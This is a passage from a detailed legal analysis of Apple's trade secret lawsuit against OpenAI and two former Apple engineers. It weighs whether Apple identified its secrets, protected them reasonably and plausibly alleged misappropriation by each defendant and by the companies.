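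Before *Quintara*, judges in this district dismissed complaints for describing secrets too broadly. In *Vendavo v. Price f(x)* (2018), a maker of pricing software listed source code, customer lists, pricing information and marketing plans, among other things. The judge found that it had described types of information that can be trade secrets without identifying any particular secrets. *Quintara* does not clearly rule out such a dismissal.

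Lawyers interpret the new position differently. Cooley expects early dismissals to become less likely. IPWatchdog's *Beyond State Law* (2025) argues that a DTSA plaintiff in California must still distinguish its secret from general knowledge in the trade before discovery. Apple probably has to meet a similar standard, but with allegations rather than proof, and without disclosing the secret's technical content.

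### Why Apple avoids describing its secrets

Apple argued in its opposition that describing its trade secrets in detail in a public filing would disclose them. This is a real problem because the law protects only information that is not generally known, so a public description detailed enough to identify the secrets could also end their protection.

Even a partial description of a trade secret can harm its owner. Gould quoted an opinion from another appeals court, in *IDX Systems v. Epic Systems*, which warned that precise claims "tip off a business rival to where the real secrets lie". Apple's other competitors can also read its complaint. If Apple said that one step in testing its logic boards was the valuable one, they would know where to direct their own research.

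But Apple could have sought to add a sealed list to its complaint instead of publishing the details. Courts can let a party file sensitive passages under seal, as InteliClear did with its designer's statement. Cult of Mac's *Apple urges judge not to dismiss its trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI* reports Apple's position that such detail belongs in discovery. That explains why Apple would keep the details out of public view, but not why it could not give them to the judge and the defendants privately.

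Plaintiffs also have a tactical reason to wait before listing their secrets, because a company that commits to a short list may find it hard to add to it after seeing the defendant's files. This tactic troubled the trial judge in *InteliClear*, and it is a fair worry for OpenAI, since Apple expects discovery to reveal much more than it knows now.

### The logic-board presentation

The presentation that Liu allegedly downloaded is a good test of OpenAI's three links because Apple has described it more fully than most of its other claimed trade secrets.

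To satisfy the first link, Apple has to identify the secret. It has named a presentation and its subject, and PPC Land puts the length at more than a thousand pages. That length could become a problem, because a thousand pages on making and testing circuit boards must include a lot that any electronics manufacturer knows. In *IDX*, the court rejected a 43-page description of a software package because it did not separate the secrets from everything else in the software. OpenAI could make the same objection at summary judgment, and Apple would then have to point to particular test sequences, tolerances or process steps. For now, the judge needs only a reasonable inference that the presentation contains at least one trade secret. An internal Apple presentation on how it builds and tests its boards easily supports that inference.

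The second link is the reason the information qualifies for protection. Test procedures are valuable because they record what tends to go wrong in production and how to catch it, so a company building its first devices could avoid much trial and error by reading them. Lowenstein Sandler notes that Apple emphasizes its years of investment and OpenAI's alleged ability to speed up its hardware program without investing as much. Apple's manufacturing partners presumably know some of what is in the presentation, but that does not defeat the claim because, as Gould's opinion confirms, a company can share a secret in confidence with employees, licensees and others without losing protection. Apple must also have taken reasonable measures to protect the presentation, and OpenAI's best chance of breaking the second link is to argue that Apple did not.

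For the third link, Apple alleges that Liu downloaded the presentation from Apple's network storage while working for OpenAI. If he knew he had no right to it, the download could be misappropriation even if he never opened the file again. The defendants reply that Apple employees directed the downloads for Apple's benefit, so this link depends on what Liu was doing and whether he had permission.

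If Apple's account of the downloads is plausible, Apple has alleged every step of a claim against Liu, but not against OpenAI, because it has not alleged that Liu gave the company any file. A trade secrets suit by Elon Musk's company xAI also failed because it did not allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

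### Apple's supply chain knowledge

Apple's claim to its supply chain knowledge is much weaker. Apple describes its "systems-level integration knowledge" as "a trade secret in its own right" in the complaint, as quoted by Lowenstein Sandler. Apple uses the term to mean the confidential coordination of its suppliers, their suppliers, its vendors and its internal teams.

This describes something Apple is good at, but it does not identify what Apple knows that an experienced operations manager elsewhere does not, as *InteliClear* requires. Apple could argue that a combination of ordinary elements can be a secret. InteliClear did rely on how the parts of its database fitted together, but it also listed those parts. Apple could similarly identify, for example, a plan showing which supplier makes which component, in what volume, and who takes over if a factory fails.

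The second link is doubtful too. Apple says nobody can match the resulting efficiency and speed without its many years of investment. That may well be true, but an ability can be valuable and hard to copy without being secret. Apple has also published lists of its main suppliers, so some of the network is public.

Apple objects that OpenAI "trivialize[s]" its secrets as "mere 'supplier relationships'" and then questions whether all such relationships are confidential. Apple has a point, because a supplier's prices, capacity and process settings can be secret even when its name is not. But Apple should have identified some of those details in response.

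The third link is the hardest to find. Knowledge this general has no file name or download date, and people who spent years managing suppliers remember much of it. Apple comes closest with its allegation that OpenAI got one of Apple's manufacturing partners to perform a proprietary metal-finishing process, but that concerns one process at one supplier. If the process is a trade secret, Apple can try to establish all three links for it without claiming the coordination of its whole supply chain as a trade secret.

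Judge Davila could accept OpenAI's argument about the supply chain but reject it for the presentation. A claim can survive with one well-identified secret, so Apple's broad categories should not defeat the claim against Liu. They are a bigger problem for the claims against Tan and the companies, where Apple relies more on interviews, physical parts and know-how than on named files.

In a September brief, Apple alleged that Liu used an Apple MacBook to download a "highly confidential" circuit schematic and then loaded it into LTspice, a circuit simulator, Gizmodo reported. A single schematic is easier to identify than a thousand-page presentation. The allegation came too late to fix the July complaint, but it gives the judge a reason to let Apple file a better one if he finds the original too vague.

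### Personal iCloud accounts

OpenAI also challenges how Apple protected its trade secrets. According to Axios, OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the motion that Apple encouraged employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work, which mixed company files with private ones.

9to5Mac's *Apple lawsuit against OpenAI says iCloud mess didn't play a role* draws on a report by The Information, a technology news site, to describe how Apple employees use personal iCloud accounts for work. Apple often gives new employees an iPhone and a Mac, pays for a large amount of iCloud storage and encourages them to use their existing Apple accounts. Colleagues then share internal documents with those accounts. When someone leaves, Apple cuts off the folders it manages, but documents that colleagues shared directly may stay available and even keep updating, so a former employee could receive a new version of a confidential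 document without doing anything. Apple apparently does this so that employees don't have to carry separate phones for work and home, but 9to5Mac thought the practice created "a significant security hole".

The messages OpenAI published fit parts of this description. Liu wrote on January 23 that the Apple folder in his iCloud contained mainly files that others had shared with him. A week later he noticed that "the folder is gone from my iCloud". Apple may have removed it as part of closing his access, but the messages do not show what happened.

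But Apple says the downloads in its complaint came from a different storage service. John Gruber of Daring Fireball thinks it was extremely likely Box, a file-sharing service that Apple uses widely. Liu's March 5 message about a diagram in "our team box folder" supports his guess.

If Apple is right, the iCloud arrangement has little to do with the logic-board presentation. The DTSA requires reasonable measures to keep "such information" secret, meaning the information the plaintiff is suing over. Careless handling of other documents would not show that Apple left this presentation unprotected, though it might suggest that the company is careless in general. The iCloud argument could matter later, however, because Apple also wants discovery into what Liu opened through his personal accounts. If Apple claims any of those files as trade secrets, it will have to defend how it stored them.

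### Residual access

OpenAI's argument about residual access, meaning access that former employees keep after they leave, relates more directly to the alleged downloads. In its August 3 post, OpenAI called this "a common issue with Apple" and said that some former employees can still reach files they do not want or know about. In their reply brief, the defendants said that Liu's Apple login stayed active after he left, that Apple later asked him to help find files, and that Apple employees used his login to download documents. They argued that these facts alone require the judge to dismiss the trade secret claims.

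According to iClarified, the defendants presented all of this as Apple's own allegations. Apple had already disputed part of that description in its opposition, saying that the complaint does not allege that Liu helped his old manager or that colleagues used his iCloud account. The complaint does allege that Liu reached the network storage by exploiting an authentication bug, a flaw in the system that checks who is logging in.

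Whether Apple took reasonable care depends partly on how Liu got access. A jury could reasonably decide that it did not if Apple routinely left former employees' accounts open and knew it. But if a rare and unknown bug let Liu in, Apple may not have been able to foresee that its precautions would fail. OpenAI has offered little public evidence that the problem was common, and at this stage the judge has to accept Apple's version if it is plausible.

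### What counts as reasonable

The DTSA requires only reasonable measures to protect secrecy. In *InteliClear*, Judge Gould pointed to encryption and to agreements that required customers to keep the system confidential, and he repeated an earlier holding that "confidentiality provisions constitute reasonable steps to maintain secrecy." He was deciding only whether InteliClear had enough evidence to survive summary judgment, but that is more than Apple has to show on a motion to dismiss.

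In *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), an appeals court applying Texas law held that DuPont did not have to guard against spying from the air by putting an expensive temporary cover over a chemical plant it was building in Texas. Two photographers had flown over the plant before it had a roof and taken pictures that could have revealed a secret method of making methanol. Apple would presumably like Davila to see the authentication bug as a similar gap in security. The comparison is imperfect, because closing a former employee's account is cheap and routine.

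Lowenstein Sandler lists the precautions Apple describes in its complaint: confidentiality and intellectual property agreements, limits on use, access controls, physical security, training, and procedures for departing employees. Apple also alleges that OpenAI recruits received an internal document, marked "Need to Know", that described the security checks Apple carries out when people leave. This allegation supports Apple's claim that it protected its secrets, because the document would be useful to the recruits only if Apple did make such checks.

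Liu's departure casts doubt on those procedures. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to end access promptly and recover devices when employees leave. By Apple's own account, Liu could still reach its network storage weeks after he left, and he never returned at least one Apple laptop. The firm's advice is stricter than the legal minimum, but a jury may wonder how Apple missed both problems.

That would be a question for trial. According to KNTS, Apple argues that its opponents' claims about its security practices are outside evidence that does not belong in a motion to dismiss. This objection is strong against the iCloud argument, which depends on facts OpenAI supplied. It is weaker against the argument about Liu's access, because Apple had to describe that access to accuse him of exploiting it. Even so, one failure alongside many precautions does not make it implausible that Apple took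 reasonable measures, so OpenAI is unlikely to win dismissal on this ground.

OpenAI may find the working login more useful for defending Liu himself. An engineer whose old password still works and whose former colleagues keep asking him for help has a better excuse for thinking he is allowed to open the files than one who breaks in.

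## Whether Apple's account shows misappropriation by Liu and Tan

Both sides accept that Liu could still access Apple's files after he left. They disagree about how he got access, why he downloaded files and whether anyone at Apple had asked him to. The dispute about Tan is mostly about his conversations with job candidates. Apple has described what he asked them to bring and discuss, but has said much less about what they gave him.

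### What Apple alleges against Liu

According to Forlini's summary of the complaint, Liu kept at least one Apple laptop, did not respond to requests for an exit interview and never confirmed that he had returned all his devices. The News International's *3 things former engineer 'took' From Apple, per OpenAI lawsuit* (2026) dates Liu's discovery of the authentication bug to early February. Apple says the bug let him access its network storage from the laptop he had kept. "LOL, I found out I can access the [network storage], so funny," he wrote to Alyssa Peng, who still worked at Apple. He then allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI.

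Apple also alleges that, before Peng left, Liu used her work computer to get into Apple's corporate network. That would not have required a bug or a leftover login, so OpenAI's argument about residual access does not explain it.

The DTSA's definition of improper means includes "espionage through electronic or other means", which could cover copying files through a security flaw. But Liu must also have known, or had reason to know, that he was getting the files improperly. The message to Peng matters most on this point. Apple treats it as a celebration, but it could also be the reaction of an engineer amused that his old employer had forgotten to lock him out. On either reading, Liu had noticed that he had access he did not expect.

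According to Lowenstein Sandler, Apple says it has forensic evidence that Liu opened its internal network folders after leaving the company, though Apple does not have to produce that evidence yet.

### OpenAI's explanations for the downloads

OpenAI's main explanation is that Liu was helping former colleagues who had asked him for information. Its lawyers also suggested that a computer could have downloaded the files automatically while syncing with an online account, without Liu's knowledge, according to Cult of Mac.

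If syncing explained every download, Liu would have a complete defense, because he would not have known he was acquiring anything. But this explanation fits poorly with the first, since an engineer who fetches documents for colleagues knows he is downloading them. Each explanation could account for different files, and lawyers may argue alternatives. Still, Liu's message makes it hard to believe he was unaware of his access.

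In its opposition, quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple answered that the messages OpenAI published offer "an innocent explanation for conduct the Complaint does not accuse". Apple is suing over the downloads, not over Liu's answers to his former manager. It added that the defendants had cited nothing to suggest that anyone at the company knew of the downloads or approved them.

In their reply, the defendants said that Apple employees had directed the downloads for Apple's benefit, according to iClarified. They also said that Liu sent the text about network storage to an Apple employee after a colleague had asked him for help finding documents. The first point would be a serious defense if they could prove it. The second helps them less than it seems to, because the Apple employee was Peng, who soon joined Liu at OpenAI and who Apple alleges was coached by Liu for her interview.

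OpenAI repeated the explanation on August 31, when it opposed the injunction. It said Liu had opened the files "on behalf of Apple employees, for Apple work purposes", according to Welch (2026) in *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*.

### Comparing the dates and the kinds of access

The messages OpenAI published and the downloads Apple describes overlap in time, but they mostly concern different files and different ways of reaching them.

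| Date in 2026 (California) | Event | Where the information was | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan. 22–30 | A colleague copies Liu's files and uses his iCloud account, then signs out | Liu's own files and his personal iCloud | OpenAI |
| Early February | Liu finds that he can still open Apple's network storage and tells Peng | Network storage | Apple |
| Feb. 13 | The colleague asks Liu a technical question | Apparently Liu's memory | OpenAI |
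| February–April | Liu downloads dozens of files | Network storage | Apple |
| March 5 | Liu tells a group which diagram to look for and whom to ask | The team's Box folder | OpenAI |

The colleague's copying cannot easily explain the downloads. It finished on January 30, when the colleague signed out of Liu's iCloud account, and Apple dates the first downloads to February. Also on January 30, Liu wrote that if anything was missing, the colleague might need to ask "IST", apparently Apple's internal technology department, for a backup, and he did not offer to retrieve it himself.

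OpenAI published no messages from the two weeks between January 30 and February 13, when Liu allegedly discovered the bug. The request for help finding documents, which supposedly came before his text to Peng, is therefore not in the published messages unless the defendants mean the January handover. The defendants may have other messages that show it.

The question on February 13 did not require a file either. Liu replied within minutes, apparently from memory.

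The two accounts are closest on March 5, when Liu directed his former colleagues to a folder in Box, probably the storage service that Apple's claim concerns. He answered about twelve minutes after the question, so he had time to open the folder and check. But he wrote that there "should be" a certain item in it, which sounds more like memory. Even if he did look, he was telling Apple employees where to find a document in their own team's folder, which they could open themselves.

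The main weakness in OpenAI's explanation is that current employees rarely need a former employee to download files from their company's storage, although they may well need him to tell them where the files are. No one in the published messages asks Liu to download anything from that storage or send it to anyone. He might have downloaded one or two files in the course of answering questions, but dozens over several weeks would be harder to explain that way.

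The messages help Liu in one respect, because they show that someone senior to him was comfortable discussing confidential Apple work with him after he had left, and apparently sent him a schematic. An engineer might honestly conclude that Apple did not mind him looking at its files. Deciding whether Liu did think so, and whether a manager had the authority to let him, would require testimony and a look at Apple's internal rules. But for the motion to dismiss, Apple's allegations make it plausible that Liu acquired files he knew he had no right to take.

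### The help Liu allegedly gave Peng

Apple's allegations about Peng do not depend on the storage bug. Apple says that after Liu left in January, Peng kept discussing confidential projects with him until she left in April, so that "a steadily flowing stream" of trade secret information reached him at OpenAI. It also says he told her which proprietary materials to study for her OpenAI interview, knowing that OpenAI would value the information. When she left, he allegedly told her which files to take and helped her copy them without alerting Apple's security team.

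According to MacRumors, Apple added in its injunction request that a former employee had met Liu and Peng before the interview and discussed proprietary information about unannounced products with them.

Peng's alleged conversations with Liu support a misappropriation claim more directly than the instruction to study. If she told him an Apple secret while he worked for OpenAI, he acquired it from someone who was breaching a duty of secrecy. After eight years at Apple, he would have had good reason to know that. The instruction to study is weaker legally because Peng could presumably read the materials as part of her job, and reading them did not give them to anyone else. Apple would still need facts suggesting that she disclosed something in the interview.

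OpenAI's account of a helpful former employee does not answer this, because the information was allegedly moving from Apple to Liu. The defendants' better argument is their general objection that Apple has not identified which secret passed to whom. A "stream" of information is the kind of broad description that *InteliClear* warns against. The allegation that Liu chose particular files for Peng to take is more promising for Apple, provided it can identify those files.

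Some of the evidence should be in the pair's conversations on LINE, a messaging app. On October 13 Judge Davila ordered the defendants to hand over all of those conversations since January 1. By then the two sides' forensic experts were arguing about Liu's devices. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the order, Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used an Apple trade secret file in March, and that in June he had told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" (which normally erases a device) and then to use them more.

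The defendants' expert reported no evidence that Liu had used a purported trade secret file with any AI platform. This finding is narrow, because an engineer can use a circuit schematic without giving it to an AI model. The defendants also pointed out that Apple does not argue that Liu or Peng deleted or restored anything. Liu's alleged June message came before the lawsuit, so he was not reacting to being sued, though he might still have wanted to hide something. The judge declined to choose between the experts.

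Apple put its case more strongly in its August 31 filing. It said a MacBook that OpenAI had "only recently" handed over showed that "Mr. Liu and others at OpenAI were well aware" of his continuing access to Apple's cloud storage, according to Welch. It also said that Liu had sent a colleague instructions for destroying evidence and that she had agreed to follow them. If Apple is right about the MacBook, the suggestion that Liu's devices synced without his knowledge is very hard to believe.

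### Which documents the judge may read

Neither the published messages nor the MacBook is part of the complaint, so the judge could consider them on a motion to dismiss only under an exception. The two main ones are incorporation by reference and judicial notice. The Ninth Circuit set limits on both in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018), a shareholder lawsuit. Orexigen had attached a large set of documents to its motion to dismiss. The trial judge considered most of them, and the Ninth Circuit held that this was improper for several.

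Incorporation by reference lets a judge treat a document as part of the complaint if the plaintiff refers to it extensively or if it forms the basis of a claim. The rule stops a plaintiff from quoting a damaging sentence and omitting the next one that explains it. Under *Khoja*, a document ordinarily does not qualify if it merely supports a defense. Even when a document qualifies, the judge may not assume its contents are true just to contradict facts the plaintiff has properly alleged.

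Judicial notice covers facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, because they are generally known or anyone can check them in a reliable source. For example, a judge can take judicial notice that a company filed a report on a certain day without accepting that everything in the report is correct.

The Ninth Circuit worried that defendants would use these exceptions to tell their own version of events before the plaintiff could gather evidence. Apple raises the same objection to the text messages, codename website and interview guide that the defendants submitted.

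The judge should not consider Liu's conversations with his former manager in deciding whether to dismiss, because Apple did not base its claim on them and the defendants want to use them for a defense. The "LOL" message is different because Apple quotes it to show what Liu knew. The defendants would have a good argument that the judge should read the rest of that conversation with Peng. If a colleague's request for documents appears just before the message, the message would look more innocent, though the request would not show that Apple had approved weeks of downloads.

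The judge could take judicial notice that the codename website exists and lists certain names, but he could not conclude from it that Tan learned the names there, or that a candidate revealed nothing when Tan used them. The interview guide is even less suitable for judicial notice, because OpenAI wrote it and it can show how the company meant interviews to go, but not what Tan said in one.

The judge can consider evidence outside the complaint, but Rule 12(d) then requires him to treat the motion as one for summary judgment and give both sides a reasonable opportunity to present evidence. That would defeat much of the purpose of seeking an early dismissal, and Apple would then present the MacBook as evidence. On an ordinary motion to dismiss, Apple could not rely on outside evidence either, so it would have to add the forensic findings to its complaint to use them.

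### What Tan asked candidates to bring

Apple's best-known allegation against Tan concerns a "show and tell" session in front of OpenAI's hardware team. According to Apple's opposition, he told a woman who then worked at Apple to bring "some parts [she] worked on". His examples included batteries, logic boards and shields, which are metal covers that protect components from electrical interference.

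Forlini reports that Apple also accuses him of asking candidates for prototypes, computer-aided design files and supplier information. One Apple employee allegedly replied that he "didn't even know we could take those from the office".

OpenAI says Tan followed normal recruiting practice. Engineers and designers often bring examples of their work to interviews, and the defendants say the examples here were parts from products that anyone could buy. Apple replied that nobody needs a show and tell for products that are already widely available. That goes too far, since an engineer might use a part from a phone on sale to explain which problem she solved. But in explaining it she could also reveal secrets that nobody could learn by taking the phone apart and measuring the part, such as which earlier designs failed or what Apple learned from testing them.

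The defendants replied that Tan had asked for "shipped" parts, meaning parts from products Apple had already released. In their brief, quoted by 9to5Mac, they argued that Apple had turned a "request that a candidate bring 'parts'" into "assumed receipt of confidential information."

This is their strongest argument about Tan. Persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy counts as improper means, but misappropriation also requires that Tan obtained a secret that way. If the woman neither brought nor said anything confidential, Tan may have behaved badly without misappropriating anything. Apple's brief describes what he asked her to bring but not, in the passages about the request, what she brought.

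The defendants rely too heavily on the word "shipped." It may explain the batteries and boards, but design files do not come with a phone, and a prototype can reveal ideas that Apple rejected or has yet to release. The employee's surprise also suggests he thought the request covered things Apple normally kept in the office.

### The questions about an unreleased project

Apple has a better basis for inferring that Tan received information in another interview. Apple says in its opposition, quoted by 9to5Mac, that a candidate took screenshots and saved files about a secret project hours before it, and that Tan then asked about that project. Apple also says that Tan used internal codenames to question candidates about unreleased products.

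OpenAI's evidence that the codenames were public does not rebut this allegation, because Tan could have read a codename on a website and still used it to ask for secret information. The defendants respond more directly when they argue that Apple assumes the candidate disclosed the downloaded material and treats Tan's question as proof of that disclosure.

They are right that Apple does not report what the candidate said, and if he or she declined to discuss the project, Tan acquired nothing. But job candidates usually try to answer an interviewer's questions, and this one had allegedly been collecting files on the same subject a few hours earlier. It is reasonable to infer that Tan and the candidate discussed at least some of what was in those files. As a former Apple vice president, Tan would also have known better than most interviewers what Apple considered secret.

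Apple would still have to identify the information, not just the project, because a candidate can talk about a confidential project in general terms without revealing a trade secret. Apple may be able to do this using the files, since it knows which ones the candidate downloaded and can describe them to the judge under seal.

### The offboarding document

Apple alleges that before Tan left, he obtained an internal document about its security checks for departing employees, and that his recruits later used it to avoid those checks. The defendants do not deny that he kept the document, but they say he did so to help new hires follow Apple's procedures.

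That explanation is possible, but Apple also alleges that Tan told recruits not to reveal that they were going to OpenAI, "so they can stay at Apple as long as they can". Someone who mainly wanted recruits to follow Apple's procedures would have had little reason to help them delay those procedures. But employees often keep quiet about a new job for ordinary reasons, such as wanting to be paid until they leave.

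The document is probably more useful to Apple as evidence of Tan's intentions than as a trade secret. A list of exit checks may not gain economic value from being secret, although Apple could argue that it is valuable to a competitor that wants to recruit Apple's staff and get Apple's files. Apple also alleges that Tan emailed himself supplier information before he left. That allegation is easier to connect to a trade secret claim if the emails contained prices, capacities or other details that Apple and its suppliers keep private.

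### Who gets the benefit of an inference

Apple treats the defendants' phrase "at least equally plausible" as a concession that saves its complaint under *Starr v. Baca*. That decision lets a judge choose the defendant's explanation only when it is so convincing that the plaintiff's is implausible.

However, the phrase was not necessarily a mistake. In *In re Century Aluminum* (2013), the Ninth Circuit considered a suit by investors who had to show that their shares came from a particular stock offering. The facts in their complaint were consistent with that, but also with the shares having already been on the market. The court upheld the dismissal. It held that when only one of two explanations can be true and only one makes the defendant liable, facts that fit both equally well are not enough, and the plaintiff must allege some fact that tends to rule out the innocent explanation.

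OpenAI can cite *Century Aluminum* against Apple's reliance on the request for parts, because asking a candidate to bring examples of their work fits an ordinary interview as well as an attempt to get secrets. The employee's surprise and the request for prototypes support Apple's explanation, but they do not show that anyone handed anything over. The candidate's downloads are better evidence, since an ordinary interview does not require anyone to collect confidential files that morning or the night before. Apple has an easier case against Liu, because his message, the number of files and the weeks over which he allegedly downloaded them all count against an accident or an occasional favor.

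The defendants' arguments therefore vary in how well they suit a motion to dismiss:

| Defendants' argument | Can the judge decide it from the complaint? |
|---|---|
| Apple employees directed Liu's downloads | No. It requires the requests themselves and testimony about who made them |
| Liu's devices may have synced without his knowledge | No. It requires device logs, and his message to Peng points the other way |
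| Apple never alleges that a candidate gave Tan a confidential part | Yes. The judge can check what Apple alleged and decide whether an inference fills the gap |
| Tan asked only for parts from released products | Only if the complaint shows this. Otherwise it requires his messages and the candidates' testimony |
| Tan kept the offboarding document to help recruits comply | No. It concerns his motive |
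| Apple uses one person's conduct to accuse another | Yes. The judge can read each allegation separately for each defendant |

The claim against Liu should survive on the July complaint alone. The claim against Tan is a closer call. A judge could reasonably let it continue because of the interview about the unreleased project, or dismiss it and let Apple add details about the candidate's files and answers. Whether OpenAI is responsible for either man's conduct is a separate issue.

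### The new allegations about Tan's laptop

Apple's case against Tan changed considerably on November 30, when Apple asked to file an amended complaint. By then the defendants had withdrawn their motion to dismiss the original complaint. According to *Apple Now Accuses OpenAI of Taking 481 Trade Secrets, Up From 104* (Faisal, 2026), Apple now alleges that Tan copied his work MacBook onto a personal MacBook Air in late January 2024, shortly before he left. The copy allegedly included his entire work email account and tens of thousands of confidential files, among them mock-ups of possible future products and component-by-component cost breakdowns.

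According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, Apple says Tan consulted the files for more than a year from April 2024, searching for them by Apple's internal codenames. Apple says that in October 2024 he opened a presentation on the Apple Watch's costs and profit margins, which Apple had marked as confidential on every page. He allegedly put secret manufacturing costs for the iPhone and Apple Watch into material about the cost of the defendants' own devices, and sent confidential Apple information to colleagues. Apple also accuses him of trying to remove confidentiality markings from some documents.

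These allegations fill many of the gaps in the July complaint. Apple can identify the cost information, explain why a competitor that buys similar parts would want it, and describe how Tan used it. Apple no longer needs a judge to infer what a candidate said in an interview.

The defendants say the files synced accidentally and unavoidably through a personal iCloud account. That could explain why some Apple documents ended up on Tan's computer, but Apple says he used Migration Assistant, an Apple tool that moves the contents of one Mac to another only when a person starts it. Syncing also would not explain how Apple's costs got into a presentation about another company's products.

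Tan also has to explain his sworn statement of August 30 that he had taken "diligent steps" to remove all Apple information from his personal devices. Apple calls this "plainly false". It says he moved some of the files to an external drive in May 2025 before deleting them from the MacBook Air, and acknowledged the drive only after Apple asked about it during the lawsuit. Tan could have meant that he had cleaned the laptop and forgotten the drive. The drive's contents, and any record of when he last opened them, should show how believable that is.

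## The claims against the companies, the alleged harm and the contract claims

Apple's strongest evidence is against Liu, but the companies have more to lose. OpenAI owns the hardware program that an injunction could disrupt, and it could pay damages far beyond an engineer's means. To keep the companies in the case, Apple must plausibly allege either that they misappropriated its secrets themselves or that they are legally responsible for what their employees did.

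### How a company becomes liable

A company can directly misappropriate a trade secret through people acting for it. If its recruiters persuade a rival's engineer to hand over a confidential drawing, the company has acquired the drawing improperly.

A company can also be liable under respondeat superior, the rule that an employer answers for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. This applies even if its managers didn't order the act or know about it. In the bakery example, if Nora downloaded the rye schedule to develop Millstone's bread, Millstone could be liable even if she never showed it to anyone there. Millstone probably would not be liable if she downloaded it out of nostalgia. An employer can also become liable by later approving what an employee did, which is called ratification.

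Judge Davila has applied rules like these to Apple before. In *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al* (2023), Apple sued a chip startup that had hired nearly fifty of its employees, some of whom allegedly left with gigabytes of confidential files. Davila let the DTSA claim continue against three engineers but dismissed it against Rivos, with leave to amend. The engineers still worked for Apple when they took the files, so Rivos was not yet their employer and could not later ratify the taking. Apple also weakened its own case by alleging that Rivos's chief executive told recruits not to keep Apple's information.

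### Liu's downloads and Tan's interviews

The timing is better for Apple in the OpenAI case. Liu already worked for OpenAI when he allegedly downloaded the files.

Apple does not allege that Liu gave OpenAI a file, which weakens any claim that the company itself acquired the logic-board presentation. But OpenAI could still be liable under respondeat superior without receiving a file from him. Apple's harder task is to connect the downloads to Liu's job. An engineer designing hardware would have an obvious use for a guide to making and testing circuit boards, and he allegedly kept downloading for weeks, but his "LOL" message reads more like amusement than work on an assignment. A judge could reasonably infer the connection, though it is a closer question than Liu's own liability. Apple's September allegation that he loaded a schematic into a circuit simulator would help if he was working on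 an OpenAI design at the time.

Tan's conduct is easier to attribute to OpenAI. He is its chief hardware officer, and interviewing engineers is part of his job. If he obtained a secret in an interview, OpenAI could hardly argue that he was acting on his own. Apple could also argue that OpenAI knew whatever Tan knew about Apple's secrecy rules. The claim against OpenAI for Tan's interviews is therefore about as strong as the claim against Tan.

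In their reply, quoted by 9to5Mac, the defendants object that "allegations concerning one person somehow become acquisition or use by another". They are right about the two men, since Liu's downloads do not make Tan liable. Apple also cannot show use by OpenAI by combining a file that one employee kept with an unrelated project that another worked on. But the objection is weaker when applied to the companies, because a company acts only through people. Apple has to name an employee, a secret and a connection between the secret and that employee's work, and its figure of more than 400 former employees at OpenAI provides none of these.

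### Recruiting as a company practice

Apple also accuses OpenAI over what it calls OpenAI's "own independent conduct". In its complaint, Apple alleged a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level", according to JURIST. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported that by August 3 Apple was calling the situation "misappropriation at the organizational level".

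The most concrete support for these phrases is the "Technical Deep Dive", a presentation that OpenAI required from candidates. According to Lowenstein Sandler, Apple alleges that OpenAI told candidates who still worked at Apple to bring actual materials from recent projects, including "CAD/design artifacts" and prototypes. Fortune (2026) reported that Apple also says OpenAI encouraged candidates to study confidential materials beforehand.

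If OpenAI routinely gave such instructions, Apple does not have to rely on what one interviewer asked. The wording of the instructions also matters. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, Judge Rita Lin's June 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* held that asking a candidate to discuss previous work is a routine part of hiring and does not by itself induce anyone to reveal secrets. After an earlier ruling in that suit, Tishler (2026) had suggested in *XAI V. OpenAI* that xAI might save its case by alleging explicit instructions to bring confidential materials. A request for prototypes comes close to such an instruction, since engineers rarely own the prototypes they work on. "Design artifacts" is more ambiguous, because a designer might bring drawings from a published patent.

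According to iClarified, the defendants argue that Apple never alleges anyone received specific trade secrets during interviews. Apple therefore needs at least one candidate who complied, and its best example is the one who allegedly saved files hours before meeting Tan. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reported that Davila later ordered OpenAI to provide more details of its recruitment practices, which may help Apple find others.

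Apple's allegations about how OpenAI helped recruits leave are less useful for this purpose. Rivos had also advised recruits on what to say to their Apple managers, and Davila held that helping people change jobs was not the same as acquiring trade secrets. But OpenAI allegedly helped recruits keep their access and prepare for Apple's security checks, which suggests a worse motive. In *Rivos*, the chief executive's warning to recruits helped the startup because Apple's own complaint included the warning. OpenAI's claim that Tan gave similar warnings comes only from its August 3 post.

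### The approach to a metal-finishing supplier

Apple accuses OpenAI of approaching Apple's partners with confidential information about Apple, Axios reported. In the most detailed allegation, OpenAI asked a known Apple partner to carry out Apple's multistep metal-finishing process and misled it into believing Apple had agreed. This claim does not require that an employee took a file, and whoever approached the supplier was presumably acting for the companies' hardware program. If they lied to get a trade secret, they acquired it by improper means.

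The defendants reply that Apple is really alleging fraud and has not met Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a plaintiff to describe fraud "with particularity". In the Ninth Circuit, Apple would have to say who made a false statement to the supplier, what it was, and when, where and how they made it. Under *Vess v. Ciba-Geigy* (2003), the rule can apply to allegations of fraud inside a claim that does not otherwise require fraud. If the details fall short, the judge disregards the alleged deception and considers what is left, which here would be a company making an ordinary business request to a supplier for a metal finish.

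OpenAI could also argue that it never obtained the secret itself. In *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), a California appeals court held that a customer running software allegedly built from another company's stolen source code was not using the secrets in that code. The court compared the customer to a person who eats a pie without using the recipe. OpenAI could say that it wanted finished metal parts, not instructions for finishing them. Apple's best response would be that OpenAI chose the supplier because the supplier knew Apple's secret process, and that OpenAI lied to get the parts.

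Who owns the process also matters. Lowenstein Sandler expects OpenAI to argue that some of the disputed knowledge reflects the suppliers' own capabilities. Apple's contract with the supplier may settle the ownership question. Apple should also be able to get much of the detail Rule 9(b) requires from its own supplier, so a dismissal for lack of detail would probably not end this claim.

### Separating io Products from OpenAI

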